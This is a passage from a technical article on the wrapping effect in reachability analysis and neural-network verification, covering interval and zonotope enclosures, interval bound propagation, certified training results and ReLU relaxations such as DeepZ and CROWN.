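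An uncertain matrix causes a more serious problem, because computing its powers can reintroduce wrapping. Suppose each entry of the matrix in the example is known only to within ±0.001. If a program computes the powers by repeated interval multiplication, the uncertainty also grows by a factor of about 1.27 per step. After 40 steps, the computed interval for every entry is about ±50, although no entry of the true power can exceed 0.017 in absolute value.

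For continuous systems, *Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters and Inputs* (Althoff, Stursberg and Buss) encloses the exponential of a matrix whose entries are intervals. Its zonotope method handles systems with up to 100 dimensions within a few seconds.

### Switching between modes

A system such as a heater with a thermostat switches from one linear equation to another when it reaches a threshold. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) explains that such switches interrupt the algorithm because the program has to intersect the reachable set with the switching condition, enclose the result in a simpler shape, and start again from there with a new matrix. With small time steps, many consecutive sets can meet the threshold, and programs often merge them into one larger set, which adds more excess.

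Occasional enclosures widen the bounds much less than an enclosure at every step. If the program in the rotation example boxes the whole set once every nine steps and runs the exact algorithm in between, the half-width never exceeds 2.2. The exact algorithm alone keeps it below 1.4, while boxing at every step makes it diverge.

### Continuous time

For a differential equation dx/dt = Ax + u, the discrete algorithm needs two additions, because inputs can vary within a step and a safety proof must cover the times between steps.

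To cover a whole time step, the program encloses the sets at the start and end of the step and the straight lines between corresponding points. It then enlarges this enclosure because real trajectories are curved. For example, a point that moves 0.1 radians around a circle of radius 1 departs from the straight line between its endpoints by at most 0.00125. The enlargement affects only the output for that time step, since the next step does not start from the enlarged set.

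Errors in the input set accumulate from step to step. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) shows that the error per step is proportional to Δt² for small steps. The number of steps is proportional to 1/Δt, so the total error is proportional to Δt. As Δt shrinks, this error tends to zero, but the excess from boxing at every step does not.

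### Choosing the accuracy in advance

The same paper uses these error estimates to choose the time step and the zonotope order automatically. The user sets the largest acceptable Hausdorff distance between the enclosure and the exact set. The program divides this allowance among errors that affect only one time step, accumulated input errors, and errors from order reduction. The allowances for the last two grow in proportion to elapsed time.

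At each step, the program halves Δt until the first two kinds of error are within their limits. It then raises the zonotope order until the reduction error is within its limit too. The program reduces only the accumulator, which is never multiplied by the matrix, so the reduction errors simply add up.

Wetzlinger and colleagues prove that this search always ends. Halving the step halves its share of the error allowance but divides the new input error by about four, so the error of a small enough step always fits within its share. The proof depends on the wrapping-free algorithm, because multiplying earlier enclosures again would remove this advantage. On an electrical circuit with two state variables, the computation took 0.26 seconds for an error limit of 0.04 and 0.55 seconds for a limit of 0.01.

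With a known error, the program can also prove that a system is unsafe. If the enclosure is at most ε too large in every direction, moving its boundary inwards by ε gives a set that lies inside the reachable set. If part of this inner set is unsafe, the system can reach an unsafe state. If only the outer enclosure touches the unsafe region, the program reduces ε and tries again.

This method settled all the linear continuous benchmarks from ARCH, a competition for reachability programs. It verified the eight safe cases, including a heat-flow model with 1,000 variables, which took 59 seconds. It also proved two variants of a space station model unsafe, in 10 and 191 seconds. Programs that experts had tuned by hand were often faster. For instance, on a 48-variable model of a hospital building, JuliaReach took 0.012 seconds and the automatic method took 2.1 seconds.

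The method cannot prove a system unsafe if some variables have no uncertainty, because the reachable set is then flat and moving its boundary inwards leaves an empty set.

### Why nonlinear systems are harder

The algorithm relies on the rule T(x + u) = Tx + Tu, which makes the effect of an old input independent of the rest of the state. Nonlinear maps do not have this property. If the map squares the state, a disturbance of 0.1 changes the next value by 0.21 when the state is 1, but by 0.61 when it is 3. An input's later effect therefore depends on the state, so the program cannot compute it once and store it.

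Replacing the map with a linear one plus an error set does not remove this dependence, because the matrix and the error set depend on the current enclosure. Excess in that enclosure can therefore enlarge later enclosures, even if the program never reduces a zonotope.

In their 2022 paper on adaptive algorithms, Wetzlinger and colleagues state that no wrapping-free algorithm exists for nonlinear systems. Special cases such as monotone maps are an exception. This still appears to be true in late 2026. The program that Krsmanović and colleagues published in November still reduces the current set and uses the result in the next step. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (October 2026), a paper on safety controllers, describes the excess as accumulating under nonlinear dynamics for intervals, ellipsoids, polytopes and zonotopes.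 In *TERA*, Iraky and Sogokon (2026) use Taylor models, which they say mitigate the wrapping effect.

Althoff and colleagues note in their survey that smaller time steps and smaller pieces of the initial set can in principle reduce the error of nonlinear enclosures to any desired level. The difficulty is the amount of computation, since the number of pieces grows exponentially with the dimension.

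Programs can also use the linear algorithm for part of a nonlinear computation. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* describes a method in which the program chooses a region around the current set and replaces the nonlinear equation there with a linear one plus a fixed error set. As long as the reachable set stays inside the region, the error set acts as an ordinary input set, and the wrapping-free algorithm applies. When the set leaves, the program undoes the last step and chooses a new region around the current set. Larger regions need fewer restarts but larger error sets, because the linear equation fits less well.

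## Passing boxes through a neural network

A neural network applies a different matrix in every layer, with nonlinear activations in between, so the wrapping-free algorithm for linear systems does not work for it. The simplest sound alternative is to enclose the set in a box after every layer, which machine-learning researchers call interval bound propagation (IBP). Its bounds are very loose for most networks, but it needs little enough computation to run millions of times during training, and the best methods for training provably robust networks now rely on it.

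IBP stores a centre c and a vector w of half-widths. As in any linear step, a layer with weights W and biases b replaces them with

Wc + b and |W|w.

The ReLUs then act on both ends of each interval, and the new ends give the new centre and half-width. Each layer takes two matrix products instead of one.

The usual aim is to prove robustness, which Albarghouthi describes as the most-studied correctness property of neural networks. A classifier computes one score per class and chooses the class with the highest score. It is robust at an image with radius ε if it chooses the same class whenever no pixel value changes by more than ε. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so ε = 2/255 allows each value to change by up to two steps. The program starts with a box around the image, with half-width ε in every coordinate, and computes an upper bound on how much each wrong class's score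 can exceed the correct class's score. If all these bounds are negative, the proof is complete.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that the smallest box around these score differences would settle the question exactly, so all the looseness comes from boxing the hidden layers. In the paper's two-layer example, the wrong class always scores at least 0.3 below the correct one, but IBP's upper bound on the wrong score minus the correct score is +0.6, so IBP can't prove that the correct class always scores higher.

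### Layers wrap as time steps do

Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and the first layer computes x₁ + x₂ + 3 and x₁ − x₂ + 3. Both results lie in [1, 5], so the ReLUs change nothing. The second layer has the same weights, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), but no biases. Its outputs are

Adding x₁ + x₂ + 3 and x₁ − x₂ + 3 gives 2x₁ + 6, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2x₂.

The exact half-width of each output is 2, twice that of the inputs. IBP adds and subtracts two intervals, both [1, 5], as if they were independent, and gets [2, 10] and [−4, 4], each with half-width 4. The general law for linear time steps applies to layers in the same way. After ten such layers, with biases large enough that the ReLUs change nothing, the exact half-width is 32 and the half-width from IBP is 1,024.

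ReLUs sometimes reduce the wrapping. If a unit's whole input interval is negative, the unit outputs 0, so its weights add nothing to the width. If the whole interval is positive, the ReLU leaves it unchanged. A ReLU acts nonlinearly on the set only if it is unstable, meaning its input interval contains both negative and positive values.

### The effect of width and depth

Real layers have hundreds of units, which makes the lost cancellation much worse. Suppose two linear layers have n hidden units between them, and all the weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The effect of one input on one output is a sum of n products, a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ, one for each hidden unit.

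IBP adds the absolute values |aₖ||bₖ|. The absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable averages √(2/π), or about 0.8, so each term averages 0.64 and the sum averages 0.64n. In the exact sum, positive and negative terms mostly cancel. It has mean 0 and standard deviation √n, and for large n it is almost Gaussian, so its absolute value averages about 0.8√n. The boxed half-width therefore exceeds the exact one by a factor of about

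0.64n / 0.8√n = 0.8√n.

The factor is about 18 for n = 500, which is roughly the width of the last hidden layer in CNN7, the seven-layer convolutional network that most papers in this field use. Smaller random weights do not reduce the factor, because they shrink both half-widths by the same proportion.

In a ReLU network with random weights, each hidden unit is inactive with probability one half at any given input. Only about n/2 paths remain, so the factor falls to 0.8√(n/2) if the input box is too small to switch any unit on or off. Mao and colleagues prove this reduction by a factor of √2 ≈ 1.414 for large n, and their simulations gave 1.417 for fully connected networks and 1.423 for convolutional ones.

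Each further linear layer of width n multiplies the excess by roughly 0.8√n. With six layers of width 500, the boxes are about 1.8 million times too wide. Mao and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound, with one such factor for every two layers. This bound still grows exponentially with depth, and it implies that the boxes in this example are at least 5,700 times too wide.

### Propagation tightness

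To compare trained networks, Mao and colleagues divide the half-width of the smallest possible output box by the half-width that IBP computes. They call the result propagation tightness. It is the reciprocal of the tightness ratio used so far, so 1 still means no excess, but values near 0 mean very loose bounds. Propagation tightness is 0.5 in the two-layer example above.

For linear layers, propagation tightness is 1 for every input box exactly when the paths satisfy the same-sign condition from the section on linear steps. This condition restricts the network severely. If no weights are zero, each hidden unit lies on four paths between any two inputs and any two outputs. The product of the four path contributions is positive because each of the unit's four weights appears in it twice. Under the same-sign condition, the product of the four overall effects of the inputs on the outputs is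 therefore positive too, so any three of their signs determine the fourth.

In a network with d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely. With d = 10, that is 19 out of 100. For instance, if two pixels both raise the score for "cat", they must either both raise or both lower the score for "dog". No two-layer linear network without zero weights can compute both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ while satisfying the condition, because three of the inputs' effects on the outputs are positive and one is negative.

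For ReLU networks, the smallest output box is too hard to compute, so Mao and colleagues measure tightness for an extremely small box around each input, where the set of active units is fixed and the network is linear. On a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the tightness estimate differed from the exact value by at most about 0.5% for radii up to 0.05, and by 2.2% at 0.1.

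### Training a network to wrap less

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is small when the correct class scores well above the others. Certified training computes the same loss from the worst score differences within the IBP bounds. Gradient descent can reduce this loss by shrinking the weights or by changing their signs so that they cancel less. For linear networks, Mao and colleagues prove under several technical conditions that reducing the part of the loss caused by the box does not lower the tightness to first order.

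Because random weights give such loose bounds, training starts with radius 0 and increases it gradually. An early version by Gowal and colleagues needed hundreds of passes through the training data to increase the radius, and it also slowly shifted the emphasis from the ordinary loss to the box loss. Later researchers dropped this shift, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) found it crucial for the best results from plain IBP.

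Adversarial training is the main alternative. It searches for a harmful change to each training image, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD), and trains on the changed image. The resulting network resists known attacks, but the method does not prove that it is robust. SABR and IBP-R combine adversarial training with box bounds. SABR passes a smaller box around a harmful change through the network, while IBP-R uses box bounds only as a weak additional penalty. Mao and colleagues compared these methods on a four-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust.

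| Training method | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Propagation tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | not given |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | not given |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
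| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

At radius 2/255, boxes are about 1,000 times too wide for the PGD network but only 1.25 times too wide for the IBP network. At both radii, networks with tighter bounds have lower ordinary accuracy. At 2/255, tighter bounds also accompany lower certified accuracy among the three certified methods, so IBP restricts the weights more than the proof requires. At 8/255, the two methods with the tightest bounds have the highest certified accuracy. The accuracies for IBP-R come from its original publication.

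A separate experiment used a three-layer network and training radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. As the radius grew, tightness rose to 0.98 under IBP training but hardly changed under PGD. The extra tightness reduced certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 and increased it from 0.01 upward. With SABR, tightness depended mainly on the size of the box passed through the network, and much less on the radius to be certified. Shrinking this box improved both accuracies until its width was 40% of the full width, by which point tightness had fallen below 0.5.

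Among IBP-trained CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers, IBP could certify the largest share of training images at 7 layers. Tightness fell up to that depth and then rose again, which suggests that keeping the boxes small in deeper networks took away too much flexibility. By contrast, widening CNN7 from half to 16 times its standard width kept increasing the certified share, though by less and less. The gains on test images were small. Doubling the width raised SABR's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 62.8% to 63.3%, but lowered IBP's at 8/255 from 34.2% to 34.0%.

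Narrow layers can widen boxes even when they lose no information about individual points. Suppose the data lie in a randomly oriented k-dimensional subspace of a much larger space. Two linear layers can compress each point to k numbers and then restore it exactly. But Mao and colleagues show that boxing after each layer multiplies the half-widths by about 0.64k on average. Even the smallest box around the exact result is wider than the input box by a factor of about 0.8√k. For k = 100, these factors are 64 and 8. A layer as wide as the input could copy it without widening the box.

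Training with bounds tighter than these loose box bounds has consistently given worse networks. Jovanović and colleagues traced this to the loss function, which becomes less continuous and harder to minimize when the bounds are tighter.

### Accuracy in 2026

Recent methods mix adversarial and box (IBP) losses. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the two. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which replaces the adversarial loss with one based on a teacher network. A second network is trained to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as an adversarially trained teacher gives on the originals, and the IBP loss is added with a small weight. When Melis and colleagues lowered this weight from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, ordinary accuracy rose, while certified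 accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent. The teacher and AD-CERT rows come from Melis and colleagues. The other rows come from Kaulen and colleagues, who list two tuned versions of each method, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
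|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained teacher | 88.7 / about 0 | 73.6 / about 0 | 46.8 / about 0 |
| IBP | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| SABR | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

The teacher's zeros come from a small test in which the verifier failed to verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Melis and colleagues report the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks in all three settings, but Kaulen and colleagues published a higher MTL-IBP result on TinyImageNet in the same month. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT leads by only about half a percentage point, close to the variation Kaulen and colleagues saw between repeated training runs.

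At radius 8/255, well-tuned plain IBP is almost as good as the newest methods, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. They also show that tuning on the test images, a common practice, inflates published results. SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, reaches 40.4% certified accuracy at 8/255.

These certified accuracies depend on a complete verifier as well as boxes. After training, the verifier splits each problem into cases until it finds an answer or runs out of time. The newer methods rely on it heavily. When Kaulen and colleagues used only CROWN, a faster verifier based on linear bounds, they could certify 50.1% of images for a retrained MTL-IBP network at 2/255, compared with 53.2% for plain IBP.

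Loose bounds now account for little of the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy. At 8/255, a standard set of attacks failed against AD-CERT on 36.7% of the images, and the verifier proved 35.8% robust, so at most 0.9% are robust but unproved. Most of the loss is in ordinary accuracy, which is 20 percentage points below the teacher's at this radius and far below the 95% or more that networks reach without robustness training.

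### Two theorems that seem to conflict

In principle, box bounds hardly limit what a network can do. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box in the region.

The result is possible because networks that compute the same function can have different box bounds. For example, max(0, 1 − max(0, x)) falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is constant elsewhere. IBP is exact for this formula because x occurs only once. The formula 1 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) gives the same values, but for x in [0, 2] its IBP bounds are [−1, 2] instead of [0, 1].

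To prove the theorem, Baader and colleagues cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and build a small network for each. Each network limits its output to the height of its slice, so IBP can overestimate it by at most δ/2. Slices well below the minimum of f on a given box are full and slices well above the maximum are empty, and IBP bounds both exactly. Slices well between the two range from empty to full. Only two slices near each end can add an error, so the total error is at most δ at each end.

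The slice networks combine bumps over blocks of a fine grid, and the number of blocks grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The theorem therefore gives no practical network for images, and it does not show whether training could find one.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove a limit on IBP using only three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 have negative labels, and 0 has a positive one. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier, such as the function 1 − |x|, can be robust at every radius below 1. However, there is no single ReLU network for which IBP can prove robustness at all these radii.

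Any such network f would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity f(−1) = f(1) = 0. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two points on a line, some interval strictly between them has IBP bounds that contain this value. Here, the value is 0 and the interval lies inside [−r, r] for some r < 1. Enlarging an input box never tightens its bounds, so the bounds for [−r, r] also contain 0 and the proof at radius r fails.

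The two theorems are compatible because the first allows a different network for each radius. At radius 0.9, the function 1 − |x| is at least 0.1 away from zero on all three intervals, so a network from the first theorem with δ = 0.05 works. Radius 0.99 leaves a margin of only 0.01 and calls for a smaller δ. As the radius approaches 1, the margin shrinks to zero, so no fixed δ > 0 is small enough for every radius. For each radius below 1, some network has an IBP proof, but no single network has one for every such radius. The three-point theorem therefore does not explain the loss of accuracy at radii well below half the distance between differently labelled images. Network size and the difficulty of training remain possible causes.

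A stricter limit applies to networks with one hidden layer, even at smaller radii. Mirman and colleagues place points 2 apart with alternating labels and require a proof at radius α ≤ 1. No network with one hidden layer can have an IBP proof for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, so nine points are too many at α = 0.5. One hidden layer is enough to classify any number of such points robustly, so the restriction comes entirely from the box analysis. The first theorem avoids this limit by using more layers.

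Exact bounds are also harder to achieve than bounds with an arbitrarily small error. For some convex, piecewise linear functions of one variable, no ReLU network has exact IBP bounds. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that tighter methods can give exact bounds for more functions of one variable. For some convex, monotone functions of several variables, however, even the most precise methods that treat each ReLU separately cannot give exact bounds, whatever network computes the function.

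## Passing zonotopes through a ReLU network

A zonotope passes through the linear part of a layer exactly, so it keeps the relations between units, which a box loses. Stable ReLUs, whose input range does not include both positive and negative values, cause no error either, because each leaves its coordinate unchanged or sets it to zero. Apart from rounding and any order reduction, all the looseness therefore comes from unstable ReLUs.

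### Enclosing an unstable ReLU

Suppose the input x of a ReLU ranges over [l, u], with l < 0 < u. The graph of y = max(0, x) is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0), then rises to (u, u). A zonotope cannot represent this bend exactly, because it can only express y as a multiple of x, plus a constant, plus a multiple of a new symbol ε between −1 and 1. The point (x, y) therefore lies in a strip between two parallel lines.

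Let the strip have slope s between 0 and 1. The highest possible lower line is y = sx, which touches the graph at the bend. The upper line must pass on or above both end points of the graph. To clear (u, u), it has to lie at least (1 − s)u above the lower line, and to clear (l, 0), at least −sl above it. The first height falls as s increases and the second rises, so the strip is thinnest where they are equal, at s = u/(u − l). (Slopes below 0 or above 1 need taller strips.) The upper line then passes through both end points, and the height is −ul/(u − l). Measuring from the middle of the strip gives the standard rule

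y = λx + μ + με, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The program multiplies the unit's row of the generator matrix by λ, adds μ to the centre, and appends one generator of length μ along the unit's axis. For the range [−1, 3], λ is 0.75 and μ is 0.375.

Between x = l and x = u, the strip is a parallelogram with area −ul. Its horizontal width is fixed, so the strip with the least vertical thickness also has the least area. The smallest convex shape containing the graph is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which has half that area. A zonotope cannot be a triangle because zonotopes are symmetric about their centres.

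The same symmetry makes the enclosure include negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces. At x = l, the lower line is at −2μ, so the range of y becomes [−2μ, u] instead of [0, u]. For the input range [−1, 3], the zonotope gives [−0.75, 3], while a box gives exactly [0, 3]. For a single ReLU, the zonotope's range can be almost twice as wide as the true one, but the zonotope also records how y rises with x, which later layers can use.

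### A two-layer network worked by hand

In the network from the previous section, both layers have the weight rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Suppose the first layer has biases of 1, the second has none, and x₁ and x₂ lie in [−0.25, 0.25]. The hidden units compute x₁ + x₂ + 1 and x₁ − x₂ + 1, which both lie in [0.5, 1.5], so both ReLUs are stable. The first layer maps the input generators (0.25, 0) and (0, 0.25) to (0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, −0.25), and the second maps these to (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). The zonotope therefore gives each output a half-width of 0.5, which is exact. A box keeps only the two hidden intervals, each with a half-width of 0.5, and the second layer adds these half-widths, giving each output a half-width of 1.

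Now remove the biases and widen the inputs to [−1, 1]. The hidden inputs h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ both lie in [−2, 2], so both ReLUs are unstable, with λ = ½ and μ = ½. After the ReLUs,

y₁ = ½h₁ + ½ + ½ε₃ and y₂ = ½h₂ + ½ + ½ε₄.

The network's first output is their sum, x₁ + 1 + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄, so the zonotope bounds it by [−1, 3]. The output's true range is [0, 2], and the box bounds it by [0, 4], which is as wide as the zonotope's interval. Choosing a slope s below ½ does not narrow the zonotope's interval, which becomes [−2s, 4 − 2s] and is still 4 wide. The zonotope and box intervals are both sound, so a program that computes both can intersect them to obtain [0, 3].

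The upper bound of 3 requires ε₃ and ε₄ to equal 1 at the same time, which cannot happen. Since max(0, h) = ½h + ½|h|, the true value of ε₃ is |h₁| − 1 and that of ε₄ is |h₂| − 1. Their sum is twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, minus 2, so it is never positive. The zonotope does not encode this constraint because it treats the fresh symbols as independent, although both depend on the same inputs, so the dependency problem returns. Zonotopes remove the wrapping effect in the linear layers, but not the abstraction error from replacing each bend with a strip.

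The size of the input set matters much more for zonotopes than for boxes. The table shows the half-width of the first output when the biases are again 1 and the inputs range over boxes of different sizes around zero.

| Input half-width | Exact | Zonotope | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.38 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 8.44 | 9 |

The zonotope is exact while the ReLUs are stable, but for very large input sets it is almost as loose as the box. The box is twice as wide as it should be even for tiny input sets, because wrapping in the linear steps widens it by the same factor whatever the set's size. Splitting the input set therefore helps zonotopes more than boxes, since most ReLUs are stable on a small enough piece. In the network without biases, shrinking an input box around zero gives no improvement, because its centre lies on the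 bends of both ReLUs.

Often only some of the units are unstable. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use the same first-layer weights without biases, inputs in [0, 1], and a single output that adds the two hidden units. One hidden unit is then stable and the other has the range [−1, 1]. The true output range is [0, 2], the standard rule gives [0, 2.5], and boxes give [0, 3]. (The paper's own calculation uses 0.5 instead of 0.25 for the offset and the fresh generator. This is still sound but widens the result to [0, 3].)

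### What happens to the errors in later layers

A fresh generator passes through later layers like any other generator. Let Dⱼ be the diagonal matrix of slopes in layer j, with 1 for active stable units, 0 for inactive ones and u/(u − l) for unstable ones. If layer k adds errors with half-widths μₖ and the network has K layers, these errors contribute

|W_K D_{K−1} W_{K−1} ⋯ D_{k+1} W_{k+1}| μₖ

to the half-widths of the output. As with linear time steps, opposite paths from the same error cancel. Errors from different units cannot cancel each other, and their absolute contributions add up. If 100 unstable units each have μ = 0.5 and feed into a later unit with weights of 1 or −1, they add 50 to its half-width, whatever the signs of the weights.

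The errors also increase one another indirectly, because wider ranges in the next layer make μ larger and make some stable units unstable. For a symmetric range [−r, r], μ is r/4, so a range that is 10% too wide gives an error that is 10% too large. A unit whose true range is [0.1, 2.1] needs no error term, but if earlier errors widen this range to [−0.1, 2.3], it needs one of about 0.05. This feedback makes the bounds get looser with depth, which a later section measures.

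Each unstable ReLU adds one generator, so the number of generators is the number of inputs plus the number of unstable ReLUs so far. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard set of test networks for aircraft collision avoidance, have five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. A zonotope for one of these networks has at most 305 generators at the output, and the matrix products take about 2 million multiplications in total. A box needs fewer than 30,000, but a laptop does either calculation in milliseconds.

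In very wide layers, the size of the generator matrix becomes a problem. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verify networks trained to imitate parts of a language model using interpretable units. For GPT-2, these networks have one hidden layer of 24,576 units between 768 inputs and 768 outputs. Adding a generator for every hidden unit would produce a 24,576 × 25,344 matrix, with about 620 million entries.

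Ladner and Althoff avoid building this matrix. The input set is a box, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range of every hidden unit, and these ranges determine all the slopes and error terms. The program can then combine the slopes with the weights before and after the ReLUs into a single 768 × 768 matrix. It encloses the errors in a box only at the output, which keeps the interval bounds just as tight because no later layer transforms the box. Computation and memory both fall by a factor of about 32, the ratio of 24,576 to 768.

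Checking one layer once took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop GPU. Enclosures of the whole language model often became too loose to be useful, so the paper bounds each layer separately, starting from sets built around sampled internal states. Joining the layers into one proof would require the output set of each block of layers to fit inside the next block's input box. The input boxes are still too small, by a factor of about 5 at layer 6 of GPT-2. At this layer, training the imitating network with a loss based on reachable sets reduced the proved bound on its difference from the language model by about 90%.

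### DeepZ and the early zonotope verifiers

The first zonotope verifier for neural networks, AI2, handled ReLUs with a general-purpose operation that was slow and imprecise. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), Singh, Gehr and colleagues replaced it with the least-area rule in a verifier called DeepZ. They proved that the rule gives the smallest area of any rule that changes only one unit's output. They also noted that minimizing the volume of the whole output zonotope would take too much computation and prevent the program from treating units one at a time. Because the least-area rule doesn't minimize that volume, it doesn't guarantee the tightest final bound.

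DeepZ also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It keeps the range of each unit exact and uses the smaller of the function's slopes at l and u. On [−1, 1], this gives a slope of 0.197 and an error term of 0.034, compared with an output half-width of 0.231.

The table shows results on networks trained with DiffAI, a method that uses set-based bounds during training. The tests used the first 100 test images of each dataset.

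| Dataset | Hidden units | Radius | Proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

The analysis took longer at larger radii because more ReLUs became unstable and each added a generator. On a small network with 610 hidden units, DeepZ was as precise as Fast-Lin, a verifier that works backwards from the output, and up to 2.5 times as fast.

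### Linear bounds computed backwards

DeepPoly and CROWN, like Fast-Lin, bound each ReLU between two straight lines and work backwards from the output instead of carrying a set forwards. To find an upper bound on an output, the program writes that output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units. It replaces each unit with a positive weight by its upper line and each unit with a negative weight by its lower line. The result is a weighted sum of the ReLUs' inputs, and therefore of the units one layer earlier. The program repeats this until only the network's inputs remain, then takes the maximum of the resulting expression over the input box.

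The two lines need not be parallel. The upper line passes through (l, 0) and (u, u) as before, but the lower line can be y = αx for any α between 0 and 1. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) describes DeepPoly as choosing either y = 0 or y = x as the lower bound for each unit. The smaller of the two possible triangles has area ½(u − l) · min(u, −l), which is never more than the parallelogram's area. For the range [−1, 3], the triangle's area is 2 and the parallelogram's is 3.

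If α = u/(u − l), the lines are parallel. Switching between them changes only the constant term, by 2μ times the weight, exactly as the fresh symbol does in a zonotope. Fast-Lin uses parallel lines with this slope, which explains why its precision matched DeepZ's.

In the network without biases, the upper lines give a first output of at most x₁ + 2, so the upper bound is 3 for every α. If both units use the same α, the lower bound is −2α. The parallel lines have α = ½ and give −1, as the zonotope does, while α = 0 gives the correct value 0 and α = 1 gives −2. α-CROWN, a newer version of CROWN, finds good slopes by gradient ascent and can use different slopes for different output bounds. Zonotope propagation has to fix one slope per ReLU before processing the later layers.

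The backward method also needs a separate pass for every hidden unit, because the two lines for a ReLU depend on its range [l, u]. Propagating a zonotope forwards gives these ranges along the way. With L layers of n units, both methods take about L²n³/2 multiplications if every ReLU is unstable, but the zonotope method takes far fewer if most are stable.

### Constrained, hybrid and polynomial zonotopes

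Several extensions of zonotopes reduce the abstraction error by describing the ReLU's bend more precisely. One of these, the constrained zonotope, adds linear inequalities that the coefficients must satisfy. Adding y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x for each unstable ReLU cuts the parallelogram down to the triangle. Linear layers still act only on the centre and generators, but finding the largest value in a given direction now requires solving a linear program instead of summing absolute values.

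In a hybrid zonotope, some coefficients can take only the values −1 and 1. One such coefficient can encode whether a ReLU is active, so the set can represent a ReLU network exactly. Computing a bound then requires solving a mixed-integer program, which may involve checking 2ᵏ combinations for k unstable ReLUs.

Polynomial zonotopes allow powers and products of the coefficients, so the set can have curved sides. On [−2, 2], for example, the ReLU lies between the curve ½h + ¼h² and the same curve raised by ¼. This band has a height of ¼, compared with 1 for the parallelogram. But finding the exact maximum of a polynomial over a box is difficult in general, so programs often compute a looser bound instead.

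The table compares all these methods on the network without biases, with inputs in [−1, 1]. The row for polynomial zonotopes uses the quadratic enclosure above and the exact range of the resulting polynomial.

| Method | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (also hybrid zonotope) | [0, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| Box | [0, 4] | [−2, 2] |
| Zonotope | [−1, 3] | [−2, 2] |
| Backward, α = 0 | [0, 3] | [−2, 2] |
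| Backward, α = 1 | [−2, 3] | [−3, 3] |
| Constrained zonotope | [0, 3] | [−2, 2] |
| Polynomial zonotope | [−0.5, 2.5] | [−2.25, 2.25] |

The constrained zonotope cannot improve on 3 because it encloses each ReLU separately in the smallest convex shape, a triangle. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both triangles allow a value of 1.5, although the ReLUs give 1. The polynomial enclosure gives the lowest upper bound of the inexact methods on the first output, but it is slightly looser than a plain box for the second.

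### Using the zonotope to discard safe inputs

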